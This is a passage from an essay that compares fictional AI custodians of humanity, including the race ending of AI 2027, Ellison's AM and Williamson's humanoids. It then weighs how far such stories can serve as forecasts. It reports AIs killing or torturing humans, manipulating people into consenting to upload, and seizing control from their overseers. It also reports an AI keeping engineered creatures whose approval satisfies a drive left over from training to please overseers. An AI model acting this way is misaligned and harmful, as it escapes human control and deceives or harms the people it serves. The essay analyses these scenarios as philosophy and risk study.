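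In "Friendship is Optimal", a story Iceman published online in 2012, a company builds an AI to run a game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The AI's goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It needs people's consent to upload them or alter their minds, so it becomes extremely good at getting consent. Uploaded people live as ponies in worlds that the AI tailors to them. The AI creates many of their friends, but these friends have minds of their own and are not just characters it plays. Readers disagree about whether the ending is happy. The AI's concern for people is sincere and close to what they would want, but it never asks whether they would have preferred a future without ponies.

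In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military computer called AM has killed everyone except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years. It hates humans for giving it a mind and leaving it trapped. When the narrator helps the other four to die, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself. Ellison leaves little doubt that this kind of survival is worse than death.

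In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills nearly everyone, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival. By 2035 the AI also keeps some bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like an office all day, look at readouts of what is going on, and excitedly approve of everything. Their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives, perhaps ones left over from training that rewarded it for pleasing its overseers. This motive gives the AI a reason to preserve human approval but nothing else about humans. The creatures may be content, but *AI 2027* treats them as part of humanity's end rather than its survival.

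In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), ten human Controllers, rather than an AI, run the world and value stability above everything else. Their officials grow babies in bottles, condition them to like the jobs they will do, and supply a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. One Controller, Mustapha Mond, argues that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. John, who grew up outside this society, claims the right to be unhappy and eventually hangs himself. Huxley invites readers to distrust contentment that others have designed for them, a worry that applies whether the keepers are humans or machines.

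| | Community | Freedom of movement | Meaningful activity | Reproduction | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Families stay together | Outings under supervision | Almost none | Families have children, but humanoids supervise sex | None |
| The Culture novels | Friends and large, loose families | Almost unlimited | Plenty, though the Minds don't need it | People choose, and by custom have one child each | Minds could read people's thoughts, but custom forbids it |
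| "Friendship is Optimal" | Friends, many of them made by the AI | Wide, but with no way back to Earth | Challenges the AI designs for each person | The AI decides which new minds to create | None |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Four fellow prisoners | Only inside the machine | Almost none | None | None |
| *AI 2027*'s race ending | Not described | Apparently none | Approval that seems to change nothing | The AI engineers the creatures | Not described |
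| *Brave New World* | Constant company, but no families | Holidays abroad, and exile for misfits | Jobs chosen before birth | Hatcheries | Very little |

### Taking away one good at a time

A story can work as an intuition pump, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for an imaginary case that draws out a judgement. The author takes one thing away from a life and keeps most of the rest the same, and readers notice whether they mind. The experience machine works this way. The woman of fifty alone in her clean, warm rooms is a cruder example, because she lacks all five goods at once and a reader who pities her can't tell which loss matters most.

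Williamson gives a clearer case in Aurora's daughter, Gay, who is eleven and dreams of being a great musician. The humanoids replace her teachers, and her playing improves. But one evening she tells her father that she is giving up the violin because she will never be as good as the humanoids, however hard she tries. She still has her family, her lessons and her instrument. She has lost only the hope that her playing could ever amount to much, but most readers will feel that this is a serious loss.

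Dennett recommends changing the details of such a case to see whether the reaction stays the same. Banks's novels provide one variation. Almost any Mind could outdo a human artist, yet Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture still make art because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are. Both authors assume that the machines are better, but they reach opposite results. Chess gives Banks some real-life support, since millions of people still play it although computers have long been able to beat the world champion. Gay's despair seems to depend on her ambition, and a child who played to amuse her friends might have kept playing.

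Aurora, by contrast, liked cooking and needlework for their own sake, and she stopped only because the humanoids took her stove and needles. She would be much less miserable if they gave these back, even though they would still cook better than she does. So the story gives more reason to fear a keeper that forbids activities than one that is just better at them.

The Culture novels can test what else people lose when they lose power. Their humans have nearly all of the five goods but could not overrule the Minds in any serious conflict. Roberts calls the Culture one of science fiction's best-loved utopias, so readers don't seem to mind this very much. This modestly supports Nesov's view that permanent disempowerment need not spoil a life.

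But Banks changes much more than who holds power. He also gives people excellent health, centuries of youth and glands that release drugs on command. Readers may dislike being powerless and still think it a fair exchange for these benefits. A better test would be to offer people the same lives in a society that humans ran themselves, and see how many still chose the Minds.

The Culture also appeals to readers partly because they trust the Minds. If the Minds behaved exactly as they do in the novels, but nobody knew whether they would still be kind next year, many readers would probably find life there less attractive, even though daily life would be the same. This is close to Sparrow's objection that people with a kind master are still not free. Banks can guarantee the Minds' good character because he invented them, but people living under a misaligned AI would have no such guarantee.

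Banks recognises one need that the Culture cannot meet by itself, people's wish not to feel useless. The Culture sends agents to help less fortunate civilisations, and Banks says this lets everyone else feel vicariously useful. Humans confined to Earth by a custodian AI would have no poorer civilisation to help, so they would have to be useful to each other.

### Why stories are poor forecasts

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that people often respond to talk of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat the films as history, as if the events had happened on another planet, though they don't believe the films are prophecies. Yudkowsky once made a similar mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain-computer interfaces would not increase intelligence much, he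 protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

Unlike a forecaster, who can spread probability over many outcomes, a storyteller has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Real stories need definite details, which make them more vivid but less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

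Yudkowsky also argues that people who ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* are taking a possibility from a film without the evidence needed to single it out. Suppose a future with humans kept in capsules, as in the film, is one of about 2^100 equally likely possibilities. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so it would take 98 bits to raise its probability to one in five, and only seven more to raise it to 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the possibility worth asking about.

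Fiction also favours futures that suit a plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films don't show humanity going extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an invasion of robots. Characters need a chance to change something, and a superintelligence might leave them none. Williamson partly acknowledges this, because his humanoids have known about Sledge's weapon all along and let him finish it only because they have a use for it.

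Contented lives also make poor plots. Banks told Roberts that he first thought of the Culture as an employer for a mercenary, because he wanted the character to fight for the good guys. The many grim stories about AI are therefore weak evidence that a good outcome is unlikely.

Authors may also offer their characters too few choices. Huxley admitted in a 1946 foreword that he had given John only an insane life in the utopia or a primitive one outside it, and said he would now add a third. So siding with John against Mond does not show that every comfortable, well-run society is bad.

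Readers also have to understand why a keeper acts as it does. The economist Jakub Growiec makes fun of this in the opening of his story *Agent 002* (2025), where he says the Greeks' gods were just like Greeks and the Lion King thinks like a human. AM's resentment and the humanoids' sense of duty are also easy to recognise. But training could give an AI motives no reader would find familiar, such as a drive to have something like a corgi approve of its laboratory.

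Agreement among several stories is weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors read each other. William Stoddard observes, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, that science fiction writers often use their stories to comment on earlier ones. Authors also choose how their stories turn out, even when the rules are much the same. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that Williamson's Prime Directive makes the same basic points as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must protect people and obey them. But in most of Asimov's robot stories people keep running their own lives. Williamson himself later wrote a novel that takes a more hopeful view of the humanoids, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*.

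*AI 2027* is a more serious attempt at prediction. It was written by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. It also has a second ending in which humans stay in control. It acknowledges that guessing the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans is like predicting the chess moves of a much better player. A reader can dispute each step of its reasoning, which is hard to do with Ellison's story. But it assumes that the AI cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects, and the deaths in 2030 illustrate that assumption without testing it. An AI with even a slight wish to spare people might have stopped building at the edge of the cities.

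### Keepers that stories rarely show

Indifferent keepers are rare in fiction, perhaps because they make poor characters. A novelist could write about the marriages and quarrels of people living under a sky full of machinery whose purpose nobody could discover, but an indifferent AI would never speak to them.

People stored as records are even harder to write about, because nothing happens to them. *AI 2027* is an exception in including both an indifferent AI and stored people, but it gives the brain scans only a couple of sentences. This outcome deserves more attention outside fiction, because storage would take an AI the fewest resources of any option.

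Stories also tend to make keepers wholly kind, cruel or overprotective. Few show an AI that lets people travel and work as they like but forbids them to have children, or one that looks after them well for 300 years and then loses interest. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginary futures is that people stop using their own imaginations. Someone who starts with AM, for example, will ask whether an AI would hate humans and may never consider that it might ignore them.
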